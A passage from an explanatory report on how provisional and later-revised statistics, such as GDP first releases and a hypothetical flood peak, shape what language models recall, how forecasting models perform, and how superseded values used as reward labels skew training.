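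But someone who knows one of Krestnikov's false rules can use it to work out the wrong answer to a new problem, which isn't possible with most first releases. Knowing that the agency first put this flood at 4,200 doesn't help predict its first figure for another river. Across many events, revisions to GDP or ordinary earthquake magnitudes go both up and down, so first releases look more like random errors and are coherent only within the documents about one event.

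In mathematics, a model can learn to multiply, which makes correct answers easier to predict than random mistakes. It can't calculate the January peak from general principles, so it has to memorise the reviewed value of 3,600 just as it would memorise the provisional 4,200. The advantage that correct solutions had over random errors may therefore not carry over to river flows. Consistency with other documents doesn't necessarily favour the first release, since reports written after the revision may correctly put the flood 100 above the previous record.

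Some provisional values err in a consistent direction, which a model could learn. Examples are recent death counts, uncorrected flows in icy rivers and first magnitudes for the very largest earthquakes. These errors are closer to Krestnikov's coherent rules. For GDP and most other series, a copied first release is better understood as a single memorised error competing with a single memorised correction. In that case, the experiments give no reason to expect training to filter out the error, and the number of copies is likely to matter most.

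### Where two stored values compete

A model may still contain the less common number even when its answer doesn't include it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for such competing facts inside four models of one to four billion parameters. They trained each model further on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, a second biography changed one fact, such as the person's university. A comparison model was trained on only one biography per person.

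A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can translate the state after each layer into a provisional guess at the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions of the model became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the comparison version kept converging on one university, while the other version became less certain again as the second university gained probability. The conflict also appeared in the final layers of the other three models.

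The researchers then tried to change the answer by adjusting attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Strengthening the 30 heads that contributed most to the suppressed answer made it outrank the other answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. This suggests that the models had stored both universities and that a fairly small shift could bring out the one they had not named.

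The same method worked in only 48 to 78 percent of cases for facts about real people and events. Pham and colleagues think this is partly because real facts appear in the original training data in uncontrolled ways. They found no single group of heads that settled conflicts in general. Their evidence suggests that the competing facts have separate pathways, and that the wording of the question affects which pathway is stronger.

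If the two flood values work this way, a model that answers 4,200 to a plain question might answer 3,600 when asked about "the approved peak," though this is an inference. The researchers added the conflicts after pretraining and gave both versions similar exposure, unlike an 80–20 split in a large corpus. They also largely did not examine the MLP layers, the other main type of component, which earlier research has linked to factual memory.

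### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A model could in principle learn which sources are more reliable and give their statements more weight during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found an early sign of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second contradicted them.

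The researchers then trained the model on new aliases without any questions and answers. It later answered questions about these aliases better if the statements about them had begun with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters. In one test, a string the model had never seen worked even better than the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

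The effect was weak or absent when the string came after the name instead of before it, which is another reason to doubt that a P after a river flow would help much. The effect also weakened when the strings were less consistently reliable, and real maturity labels vary in meaning between agencies.

The main difficulty in applying this experiment to provisional data is that the "reliable" string marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training data. If most documents about floods repeat first releases, provisional announcements will agree with more of the corpus than approved records do. A model could then learn to give provisional announcements more weight, even though they are less accurate.

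In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models prefer. They prompted 13 models with two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or other entity, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models had similar preferences. They generally favored government sources most, then newspapers, and individuals and social media users least.

Repetition reversed this order. When two social media users each supplied the same table, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table. The preference shifted almost as far when one user supplied both copies. But when the researchers showed the table only once and named both users above it, the models still favoured the government's table. The extra copy therefore had much more influence than the second user's support. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't affect their answer reduced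 the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference.

In the flood example, both 4,200 and 3,600 come from the government. A preference for official sources may lead a model to favour 4,200 over a rumour of 6,000, but it doesn't help the model choose between the two official figures. That requires information about which figure came later or passed review. If more pages copy the first release, repetition favours the figure in that release.

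Identifying a source as unreliable may not be enough either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models wrote summaries from one reliable and one unreliable document, with instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. None of the models kept the unreliable document from influencing its summaries. Like the tables in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, these documents were in the prompt, where a model can compare them. During pretraining, though, a model may process the documents containing the two flood values at different times.

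### From small models to large ones

Most of the experiments that controlled what models learned used models of at most about four billion parameters and mainly tested invented facts or mathematics problems. Larger models retain more, which could help or hurt. Pan and colleagues put the questions about conflicting accounts to Qwen3.5 models ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of questions for which a model gave both accounts rose from 2 to 32 percent. The share for which it gave only one also rose, from 17 to 59 percent, because the smallest model usually gave neither.

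Larger models may also distinguish between documents that the simple calculation treats as identical, for example by the style of a hydrology report, which could let them associate 3,600 with technical questions and 4,200 with everyday ones. Extra reasoning before an answer can also help. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, though in some cases it led a model to treat one account as the consensus and omit the other.

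Researchers can control exactly what a model has seen by using invented facts, but these lack the related information that surrounds a real statistic. None of these experiments trained a model on first releases and their revisions. A direct test could use several thousand invented rivers and vary the number of copies of each value and the wording and position of the flag. Researchers could then ask about each river with and without the flag, and repeat the test in models of different sizes. They could also add real first releases and revisions that the model had not seen, to check whether the results hold for real statistics.

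## Measured effects on recalled statistics and on forecasting models

Economists at the US Federal Reserve tested whether a language model can distinguish the first release of a statistic from the final value. For GDP growth, the model tended to mix the two, whichever one they asked for. Another group found that a different model recalled first releases almost exactly. Forecasting models that use numbers instead of text have a related problem, because developers often train them on reviewed data and then run them on early data.

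### A model that blended two versions of GDP growth

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for US GDP growth in past quarters. The model had no internet access, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. They asked for the value after all revisions in one version of the question and the value as first released in another. They told the model to reason step by step and end with a single number. Because its replies varied, they asked each question ten times per quarter and averaged the answers.

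They then looked for the mixture of the two published figures that best matched the model's answers for the years 1980 to 2019:

model's answer = a × first release + b × final value, where a + b = 1

The regression finds the weights a and b that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides across all quarters. If the model had recalled every final value correctly, a would be 0 and b would be 1.

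| The question asked for | Weight on the first release (a) | Weight on the final value (b) |
|---|---|---|
| The final value | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| The first release | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The standard errors are about 0.07, so all four weights are clearly above zero. For a real quarter, take the last one of 2025, when the advance estimate of growth was 1.4 percent and the third estimate was 0.5 percent. With 0.5 as the final value, a model that followed these weights would give

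- asked for the final value: 0.41 × 1.4 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.87 percent
- asked for the first release: 0.66 × 1.4 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 1.09 percent

Neither number matches any of the government's three estimates for that quarter. The calculation only illustrates the weights, because Claude Sonnet 3.5's training data ended in April 2024 and the 0.5 could still be revised.

The weights describe a tendency across many quarters but predict single answers poorly, as the mixture typically missed the model's answer by about 1.4 percentage points. Crane and colleagues also ran the regression without requiring the weights to add up to one. For the final-value question, this gave weights of 0.34 on the first release and 0.52 on the final value, plus a constant of 0.82. If both published figures for a quarter were −4 percent, the predicted answer would be −2.6 percent, so the model also tended to understate deep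 slumps.

Averaging the replies makes it hard to tell what the model did in any one of them. If it answered 1.4 four times and 0.5 six times, the average would be 0.86, almost the same as if it had blended the figures every time. Replies to the same question about GDP had an average standard deviation of 0.79 points. For many quarters, then, the model probably had no consistent answer and so no belief about the figure.

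The model may also have inferred some answers instead of recalling them. In slides for a talk about the study, Crane and colleagues show a full reply about the last quarter of 1945, in which the model reasoned from the end of the war and the return to peacetime production to reach −3.5 percent. The two published series follow the same booms and recessions, so a model that recalled only the general state of the economy could produce answers that correlate with both. But the weight on the first release was higher when the question specified it, which suggests that the model had learned something about how the series differ.

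### Errors by decade and the role of news coverage

The table shows the model's root-mean-square error in percentage points. Each column compares the answers with the figure the question asked for.

| Decade | Final value | First release |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.12 | 1.62 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 2.55 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.55 |

The model did better on recent decades, but better memory may not be the only reason. Economic growth was more volatile before the mid-1980s, so a model that gave answers close to the average would have made larger errors for those years.

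In the 2010s, the error for first releases was about half the error for final values. Crane and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain this. The press reports first releases widely and mostly ignores revisions, and the growth of online news since 2000 may have raised the share of first releases in the training text. This fits the expectation that a model is more likely to recall the figure that appears more often in its training data, but the researchers did not count how often each figure appeared.

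First releases may also be easier to match because they vary less. The regression results imply that final growth rates varied about 17 percent more than first releases between 1980 and 2019. That could explain some of the gap in the 2010s, but probably not an error twice as large.

The model's errors also roughly doubled for most of the four indicators studied during the last year before its training data ended, although this finding rests on few observations. Crane and colleagues point out that news stories mention a figure at once, while books and academic papers follow months or years later. A model's training data may therefore cover the latest quarters mainly through reports on provisional estimates.

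The model recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation closely, especially for years after 1990, but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. Agencies also revise unemployment and consumer price figures only slightly, so even a model that confused the initial and revised figures would rarely be far off.

### Neighbouring quarters and release dates

Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model mixed up different quarters. They asked for first releases again and told the model not to use data from later quarters. They compared its errors with the surprise in the following quarter, which is the difference between actual growth and professional forecasters' predictions. A model that followed the instruction should make errors unrelated to this surprise.

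After the researchers controlled for current and past growth and for the forecast itself, the model's errors were related to the surprise in the next quarter. Each extra point of surprise was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter in 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher in 1960 to 1989. The relationship disappeared without those controls, and also when the researchers analysed the whole period at once, so they call the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, the model's GDP figures mix neighbouring quarters as well as different releases.

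Dates help a model tell estimates apart only if it knows the release schedule. To test this, the researchers asked the model to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on a given day and to name the latest month for which an agency had published a figure. They asked about 13 monthly indicators over 60 weeks from January 2014. The model was usually right about each indicator, and when it was wrong, it was mostly off by only a few days. But on 20 percent of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure had not yet been published.

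The model also often made the opposite mistake, naming an old release after a newer one had appeared. When the researchers told it to treat both mistakes as equally bad, accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for consumer prices.

### Near-exact recall in another model

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the earliest estimate of GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to September 2023 and compared its answers with the first releases. The average error was 0.15 percentage points. For the six quarters after the model's training data ended, it was 0.95 points, which suggests that the earlier accuracy came from memory.

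GPT-4o recalled monthly job growth even more accurately for October 2014 to September 2023, when its answers differed from the first releases by an average of 0.00 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised nearly all of these figures, so a language model can store numbers exactly long after the publisher has replaced them. But for the whole period from 1990, the average error was 66 percent.

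Lopez-Lira and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4o recalled final GDP values, so their result doesn't conflict with the blending that Crane and colleagues found. It also leaves open which figure GPT-4o would give to someone who simply asked how fast the economy grew. The two studies do disagree about how precisely a model recalls first releases, and several differences between them could explain this:

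| | Crane and colleagues | Lopez-Lira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o |
| Instructions | Reason step by step, always give an estimate | Give a precise answer and a confidence level |
| Answers used | Average of ten varied replies | The most likely reply |
| Measure of error | Root mean square, which gives large misses more weight | Average absolute error |

Crane and colleagues noticed the higher accuracy in the other study and suspected that the model or the prompt was responsible. Step-by-step reasoning may have encouraged Claude to estimate a number that it would have recalled if asked directly. Neither study tested both models with both prompts, so the effects of the model and the prompt can't be separated.

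The studies agree that telling a model to ignore information after a given date works poorly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in each quarter was above 2.5 percent. It was right for 98.0 percent of the quarters after 2010, compared with 97.6 percent of the earlier ones. It was right for only 40 percent of the few quarters after its real training data ended.

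### What a model can guess without remembering

A model can also get such questions right by guessing from the period. Someone who knows only that the economy was weak around 2009 will do fairly well on questions about those quarters. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured how far such guessing can go. They asked models whether the first release of GDP growth had been above 2 percent for each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

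For comparison, the researchers used small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. One whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters that text could not have covered. Seven ordinary open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did clearly better than a set of date-limited models trained on no text from the year in question or later. The ordinary models seemed to recall which years were strong, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether they recalled individual quarters.

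This test is too coarse to separate first releases from revisions. For the last quarter of 2025, for example, 1.4 and 0.5 percent are both below 2 percent, so either figure leads to the same answer. But a test of revisions should also include this test's comparison with models that could not have learned the answer, because it would show how much of an apparent blend of the two comes from general knowledge of the period.

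Arunkumar and colleagues also searched the training corpus of one of the models, OLMo-2, for documents from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. For the period up to 2022, they found passages from 183 of 189 policy statements but from only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, which the Fed now publishes about three weeks after a meeting. The minutes add detail to the statements and do not correct them, so the two are only loosely comparable to first releases and revisions. Some matches may be quotations in news stories.

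The last document found dates from November 2, 2022, a year before the model's official training cutoff. The official cutoff may therefore be a poor guide to the latest vintage of a statistic in a model's training data.

### Evidence from newer models

All these recall studies used models from 2024. Crane and colleagues already called Claude Sonnet 3.5 "somewhat outdated" in June 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of their regression on a 2026 model. A newer model might recall both figures and distinguish between them, or its recall of the more common one might be stronger.

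Research on newer models has concentrated on live forecasts, where the model can't have seen the answer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on economic indicators before the figures were released. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected live inflation forecasts from ChatGPT and found them largely inaccurate and out of date, even though ChatGPT had seemed as good as standard methods when asked to "forecast" the past. Such tests show how much memorized data can inflate a model's apparent accuracy, but not which version of an old figure the model memorized.

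Repeating the regression would take fairly little work, since the Philadelphia Fed's archive contains the first releases. A better study would report each answer instead of an average, and would include a question that mentions neither version, because most users ask that way.

### Inflation forecasts with early and revised data

A numerical forecasting model receives its data as a separate input, so researchers can replace one vintage of the data with another and measure the effect directly. This is much harder with a number stored in a language model's weights.

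*Forecasting in the Fog* tests how data revisions affect eight models that forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Four are traditional methods, such as assuming that inflation will stay the same, and four use machine learning. The researchers refitted the models every month and made about 200 forecasts for each horizon, once with the data available at the time and once with revised data.

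Agencies revise some of the inputs far more often than others. Payroll figures change 12.9 times on average, while the consumer price index changes 5.0 times. The price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve prefers as a measure of inflation, changes 10.7 times.

Despite these revisions, the two kinds of data gave similar accuracy in most cases. The table shows typical errors in percentage points for some of the models, including those with the largest differences.

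| Model and horizon | Early data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| No change in inflation, 3 months | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Random forest, 3 months | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gradient boosting, 6 months | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting, 12 months | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Linear regression with nine inputs, 12 months | 2.17 | 1.78 |

Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many simple decision trees. Gradient boosting was more accurate with early data at the two longer horizons, while the linear regression was noticeably worse. Only one of the 24 comparisons between early and revised data was statistically significant, and the authors dismiss it as a numerical fault. However, with only about 200 overlapping forecasts, the test could have missed moderate effects.

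The models in this study were also fitted and run on the same kind of data, so the study did not measure the effect of fitting a model to revised data and then running it on early data. The study forecast consumer price inflation, which is revised very little. Forecasts of GDP growth might depend more on the data's vintage.

The choice of data had a larger effect on which inputs the random forest relied on. With revised data, PCE inflation was the most important input, moving the three-month forecast by 0.78 points on average. With early data, PCE inflation ranked sixth and moved the forecast by 0.04 points, and the model relied mainly on current consumer price inflation. The authors conclude that the model's reliance on PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight.

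This twentyfold difference may come partly from how the researchers calculated growth rates. The reported revisions changed annual GDP growth by as much as 15.1 percentage points and PCE inflation by as much as 11.1, which is implausibly large for ordinary corrections. A change of base year could produce such numbers. For example, if a price index stood at 120 last year and the agency then rescales it so that this year's value is 113 instead of 123, comparing 113 with 120 shows prices falling by about 6 percent, although they rose by 2.5 percent. If the early PCE data contained jumps like this, they would have been less useful for prediction, and the random forest could have given them little weight whether or not the real revisions mattered.

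### Solar storms and weather forecasts

Space-weather forecasters often train models on data they can't get in time for a live forecast. Spacecraft between the Earth and the Sun send measurements of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, almost immediately. Scientists later clean and combine these measurements into a curated dataset called OMNI. *On the considerations of using near real time data for space weather hazard forecasting* (2022) notes that models that forecast dangerous conditions generally use processed data of this kind.

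*Forecasting megaelectron-volt electron flux in the Earth's outer radiation belt* (2026) uses OMNI data, even though it isn't available in real time, because many values from the ACE spacecraft were unusable. *PROSWIN* (2026), which introduces a solar wind speed model, also uses OMNI. ACE's speeds have a correlation of 0.99 with OMNI's, but the paper cautions that live forecasts may still perform worse than the tests did.

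In *ARCANE*, Rüdisser, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network directly on the early data. The network is designed to detect coronal mass ejections, large eruptions from the Sun that cause the most intense magnetic storms on Earth. The archive they assembled of real-time measurements from 1998 to 2024 was missing 9.5 percent of its one-minute values. Averaging over ten minutes reduced this to 3.3 percent, and interpolating across short gaps brought it below 1 percent. According to earlier research they cite, real-time solar wind speeds and total magnetic field strengths are usually within 10 percent of the processed values.

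Rüdisser and colleagues report that using real-time data instead of science-quality data reduced the model's performance only minimally. They also found that a model trained on real-time data performed better and was more robust than one trained on science-quality data such as OMNI. Less curated training data can therefore be the better choice for a live warning system because they resemble what the system will receive.

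The detector scored only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed events and false alarms, and on average it recognised an event about a quarter of the way through. Early detection is difficult with any data, and the score rose as more data from each event came in. Experts' catalogues of past eruptions also differ, so some apparent mistakes may reflect uncertain labels.

AI weather models have a similar problem. Most of them learn from ERA5, but even its preliminary version comes out five days late. Live forecasts therefore start from operational analyses, which are estimates of the current weather that forecasting centres produce in time for each forecast. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that models trained on ERA5 perform worse when they start from these analyses than when they start from ERA5. The models feed each forecast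 into the next step, so small differences at the start can grow.

These differences have more to do with resolution and model version than with whether anyone has reviewed the data. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, explains that ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 kilometres and comes from an older version of the European centre's weather model. The current operational analysis has a resolution of about 9 kilometres and uses a newer version. The preliminary and final versions of ERA5, by contrast, are usually identical. The weather case is therefore evidence about the effects of switching datasets, and only indirect evidence about provisional records.

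To remedy this, the AIFS-SUBS team trained their model further on a combination of ERA5 and operational analyses. But *CSU-PCAST* (2025) reports that further training on US operational analyses made a rainfall model's forecasts slightly worse. The paper suggests that the model may have absorbed errors from the new data instead of learning to correct them. Rather than retrain the forecasting model, *WeatherBridge* (2026) presents a program that converts the operational data to resemble ERA5.

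## What happens when provisional values become reward labels

A language model can also learn a provisional value from its rewards. If the reference answer to a training question is an early figure that the publisher later revises, the training penalises the model for giving the revised figure. Experiments on wrong reward labels have so far used mathematics, programming and database questions, not revised statistics, so their results apply only partly to superseded labels.

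### How the reward changes the answer

In the January flood example, the superseded label gives each answer of 4,200 a reward of 1 and each answer of 3,600 a reward of 0. An answer's advantage, its reward compared with the rest of the group, determines whether training makes it more or less likely. The table shows how the advantages change as 4,200 becomes more common, assuming all other answers are 3,600.

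| Answers of 4,200, out of 16 | Advantage of each 4,200 | Advantage of each 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When one answer is 4,200 and the other 15 are 3,600, training strongly reinforces the 4,200. This continues until all 16 answers are 4,200 and their rewards no longer differ. The rewards also don't differ when no answer is 4,200, so the label has no effect on this question as long as the model never gives the old value.

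Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. Suppose a clerk mistyped the peak as 7,310. A model that gives this number once in 10,000 answers will almost never earn the reward. But it may have seen the superseded figure, 4,200, in dozens of news stories. If it gives 4,200 once in 20 answers, a group of 16 answers has a 56 percent chance of containing it at least once. Superseded labels are therefore more likely than most clerical errors to be active, and so to be reinforced by training.

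### A dataset that is right on average

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe the quality of a grader, the program that assigns the rewards, with a single number:

J = share of right answers that earn the reward − share of wrong answers that earn the reward

A perfect grader has a J of 1. At 0, the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and below 0 they favour wrong answers. In the simplest version of the theory, every answer is either right or wrong, and the share of wrong answers, p, changes at this rate:

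rate of change of p = −η × J × p² × (1 − p)² / σ

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model gives some answers of each kind, everything except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

For the flood question, the right answer is 3,600 and never earns the reward, so the first share is 0. The only wrong answers that earn it are those that say 4,200. This gives

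J = 0 − (share of the wrong answers that are 4,200)

If 4,200 is the model's only wrong answer, J is −1. If half its wrong answers are 4,200, J is −0.5. If it never gives 4,200, J is 0 and the label is inactive. Training makes 4,200 more common among the wrong answers, so J moves towards −1.

Suppose the flood question belongs to a dataset of 1,000 questions, of which 950 have current labels and 50 have superseded ones. Before training, the model gets each question right 60 percent of the time, and its wrong answers to the 50 questions always match the superseded labels. Across the dataset, 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong answers earn the reward, so J is 0.90.

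If training reached the theory's end point, the model would answer the 950 questions correctly and the 50 incorrectly. Its true accuracy would rise from 60 to 95 percent overall but fall from 60 percent to zero on the 50. A developer who measured progress with the same labels would see the score rise from 59 to 100 percent and would have no sign of the 50 errors.

Rad and colleagues' main finding is that wrong rewards slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. With perfect labels, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the square of the training time, so ten times as much training cuts it by a factor of 100. If some right answers go unrewarded, the same extra training cuts it only by a factor of 10. They also trained a model with three billion parameters to write Python programs, using artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose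 when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

This finding is less reassuring for superseded labels than for random grading errors, because the theory applies J to each question separately. If the grader flips each reward at random one time in ten, J is 0.8 on every question and training still leads to the right answers. If instead a tenth of the questions have a fixed wrong label, J is 1 on most questions and zero or negative on the rest. Where J is negative, more training makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer. An outdated label copied from an early release causes this second kind of error, because it rewards the same wrong number every time.

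Correcting the label later may not undo the damage quickly. If all 16 answers are 4,200 by the time the developer changes the label to 3,600, every answer earns 0 and the software again has no differences to learn from. According to Rad and colleagues, this kind of training can't create an answer that the model has no chance of giving. In practice, the model would probably still have a small chance of answering 3,600, so recovery might be slow but possible.

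### Experiments with wrong labels

Before 2026, some researchers reported that models learn surprisingly well from bad labels. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained only on wrong answers scored within 5 percent of one trained on clean data when tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Lv and colleagues reported a loss of only 3 percent with random rewards.

Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong labels in Shao and colleagues' data and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset's creators had recorded only one. In other cases, software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared them with the labels and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose labels were wrong.

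Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, had 8 to 10 percent lower accuracy after training on these labels than after training on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. This suggests that much of the improvement earlier studies found with wrong labels came from learning the format and from the correct labels left in the data.

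Accuracy was already 1.5 percent lower when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and the gap widened steadily to 9.8 percent when all of them were wrong. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a much larger drop, to zero accuracy, on a question with a negative J. But the benchmarks contained different problems from the training data, so a wrong label in training did not directly give the model a wrong answer to a benchmark problem.

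The wrong labels in this experiment came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so, like first releases, they were often answers it already tended to give. The model's average reward was 149 percent higher on the wrong labels, which Zhu and Kang attribute to a loop of confirmation bias in which training rewarded existing mistakes. When given several attempts at each problem, the trained model also solved up to 6.1 percent fewer problems than before training.

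Labels that a model seldom produces can still do harm. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 percent below the untrained model's, possibly because an occasional lucky match rewarded guessing.

Yang and colleagues got a milder result from inactive labels, strings that the model was very unlikely to write. They trained a model with four billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8 to 44.5 when 10 percent of the labels were inactive, but only to 36.1 when 50 percent were.

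To study real human mistakes, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. One author reviewed 600 examples and proposed corrections, which another checked. The correct query differed from the original label in 372 cases, or 62 percent. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The original labels are the closest match to superseded ones, because the annotators had tried to give correct answers, but few datasets have so many errors.

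### Why the usual corrections fall short

Several training methods try to compensate for wrong rewards. Some estimate how often the grader makes each kind of mistake and adjust the rewards accordingly. Zhu and Kang point out that these methods assume that errors occur independently and at the same rate across all questions, and that developers know the rate. They tested several methods, including one of this type, on data with 50 percent wrong labels. Even the best did only about as well as the basic algorithm, and its MATH-500 score was more than 3 percent below the score from training on clean data.

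Superseded labels break the same assumptions. Whether a label goes out of date depends on what the question is about. A first estimate of GDP growth will almost certainly change, while the boiling point of water will not. Labels can also become wrong at the same time, for example when an annual update revises five years of growth figures.

Yang and colleagues instead propose correcting labels with the model's own answers. They had noticed that when half the labels were wrong, accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose almost as fast as on the others, and fell behind only later. The model's general skill was improving, which helped it find right answers despite the labels. Their method therefore replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and has remained the most common one over several rounds. In the test with 50 percent inactive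 labels, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9.

The proof assumes that the model starts out giving the right answer more often than the wrong label. That may be true in mathematics, where skill at one problem helps with the next. It would also hold for a model that gives 3,600 in 12 answers out of 16. But a model that has read 80 documents with 4,200 and 20 with 3,600 will probably answer 4,200 most often at first, and the method would then confirm the old label.

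### What carries over to superseded labels

If only 4,200 earns the reward and the model sometimes answers 4,200, training makes it give that answer to the question more often. This follows from the training procedure, whatever the subject.

The size of the losses doesn't carry over in the same way. Zhu and Kang measured how well models solve new problems, and a wrong peak for one river teaches a model little about another's. The damage could spread if many labels came from first releases, because the model might then learn a general habit of giving the earliest figure. Crane and colleagues' results suggest that models can partly distinguish the two kinds of figure, which could make such a habit possible, but the habit itself is conjecture.

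A model that can search the web during training might find the approved peak of 3,600 on the agency's page and earn nothing for reporting it, while an answer copied from an old news story earns 1. Over many such questions, the model could learn a worse habit of relying on outdated pages over the publisher's current record.

The effect also depends on the grader's tolerance. The reviewed peak is 14 percent below the provisional one, so a grader that accepts any answer within 15 percent of the label would reward both. If the model gave only these two values, J would be 0 and training would favour neither. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the grader would still reject the reviewed value. When a revision is small, as with most changes to the unemployment rate, a grader that allows for rounding may accept both values.

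The share of superseded labels depends on the dataset. In a general collection of mathematics, programming and trivia questions, few answers would be figures that agencies revise. In a collection of questions about recent economic statistics, most labels written soon after publication could be out of date. The lowest error rate in Zhu and Kang's experiments, 10 percent, may be far above the rate in the general collection and far below the rate in the economic one.

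### What will be reported and what happened

Developers also use rewards to train models that forecast events. They choose events that occur after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorized the outcome. A first release is sometimes the right label for this kind of training.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's advance estimate of US growth in the last quarter of 2025 was 1.4 percent. That figure is the correct label for "What growth rate will the Bureau give in its advance estimate?", and no later revision can change that. As a label for "How fast did the economy grow?", it has been superseded, because the third estimate of 0.5 percent is better evidence.

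Many forecasting datasets take their labels from prediction markets, where people mostly bet on the first question. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi's *GDP* gives the terms of one such contract, on whether real GDP will increase or decrease by more than a stated percentage. The contract normally expires as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis releases the data. The exchange uses the figure the bureau shows at 10:00 a.m. on the expiration date and ignores later revisions.

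Kalshi can offer this contract at thresholds 0.1 percentage points apart. For the last quarter of 2025, the answer would be "yes" at every threshold up to 1.3 percent under the advance estimate, but only up to 0.4 percent under the third estimate. The label would therefore differ at nine thresholds, from 0.5 to 1.3 percent. Both estimates give the same answer at zero or 2 percent, so revisions matter only for thresholds near the actual growth rate.

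Under the terms, the contract also pays out if the bureau has published nothing by the latest expiration date, three months after the scheduled release. The payout is then based on the most recent estimate for the previous quarter, so a dataset that recorded only the question and the result would have a label based on the wrong quarter.

The scoring method makes a model favour what the exchange will count. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true probability of a "yes" label is q and the model forecasts p, its expected penalty is

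expected penalty = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the first release will be above 1 percent, but only a 45 percent chance that the reviewed figure will be. If the labels come from the first release, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 0.45, the best answer about the economy, has an expected penalty of about 0.27, so training would push the model towards 0.70.

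This is the right forecast for a trader who has to guess Thursday's headline number, but not for a city planning its budget, which wants to know how strong the economy really was. The short form of Kalshi's question, "Will real GDP increase by more than 1 percent?", doesn't specify whether it refers to the headline number or the economy's actual growth. The rule about revisions is in the contract's terms, so a developer who copies only the question loses it, just as an extractor loses a footer that explains the letter P.

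Even a contract's terms can leave it unclear which release counts. Kalshi's *ECONSTAT*, a general contract for economic statistics, uses "only the first non-preliminary release" unless it specifies otherwise. In one of its examples, a revised consumer price figure doesn't count if the first release fell outside the range. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics marks its first figures for monthly job growth as preliminary, so someone who read the rule literally would wait for a later estimate, while someone who followed the example would use the first.

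### When an earthquake's magnitude changes

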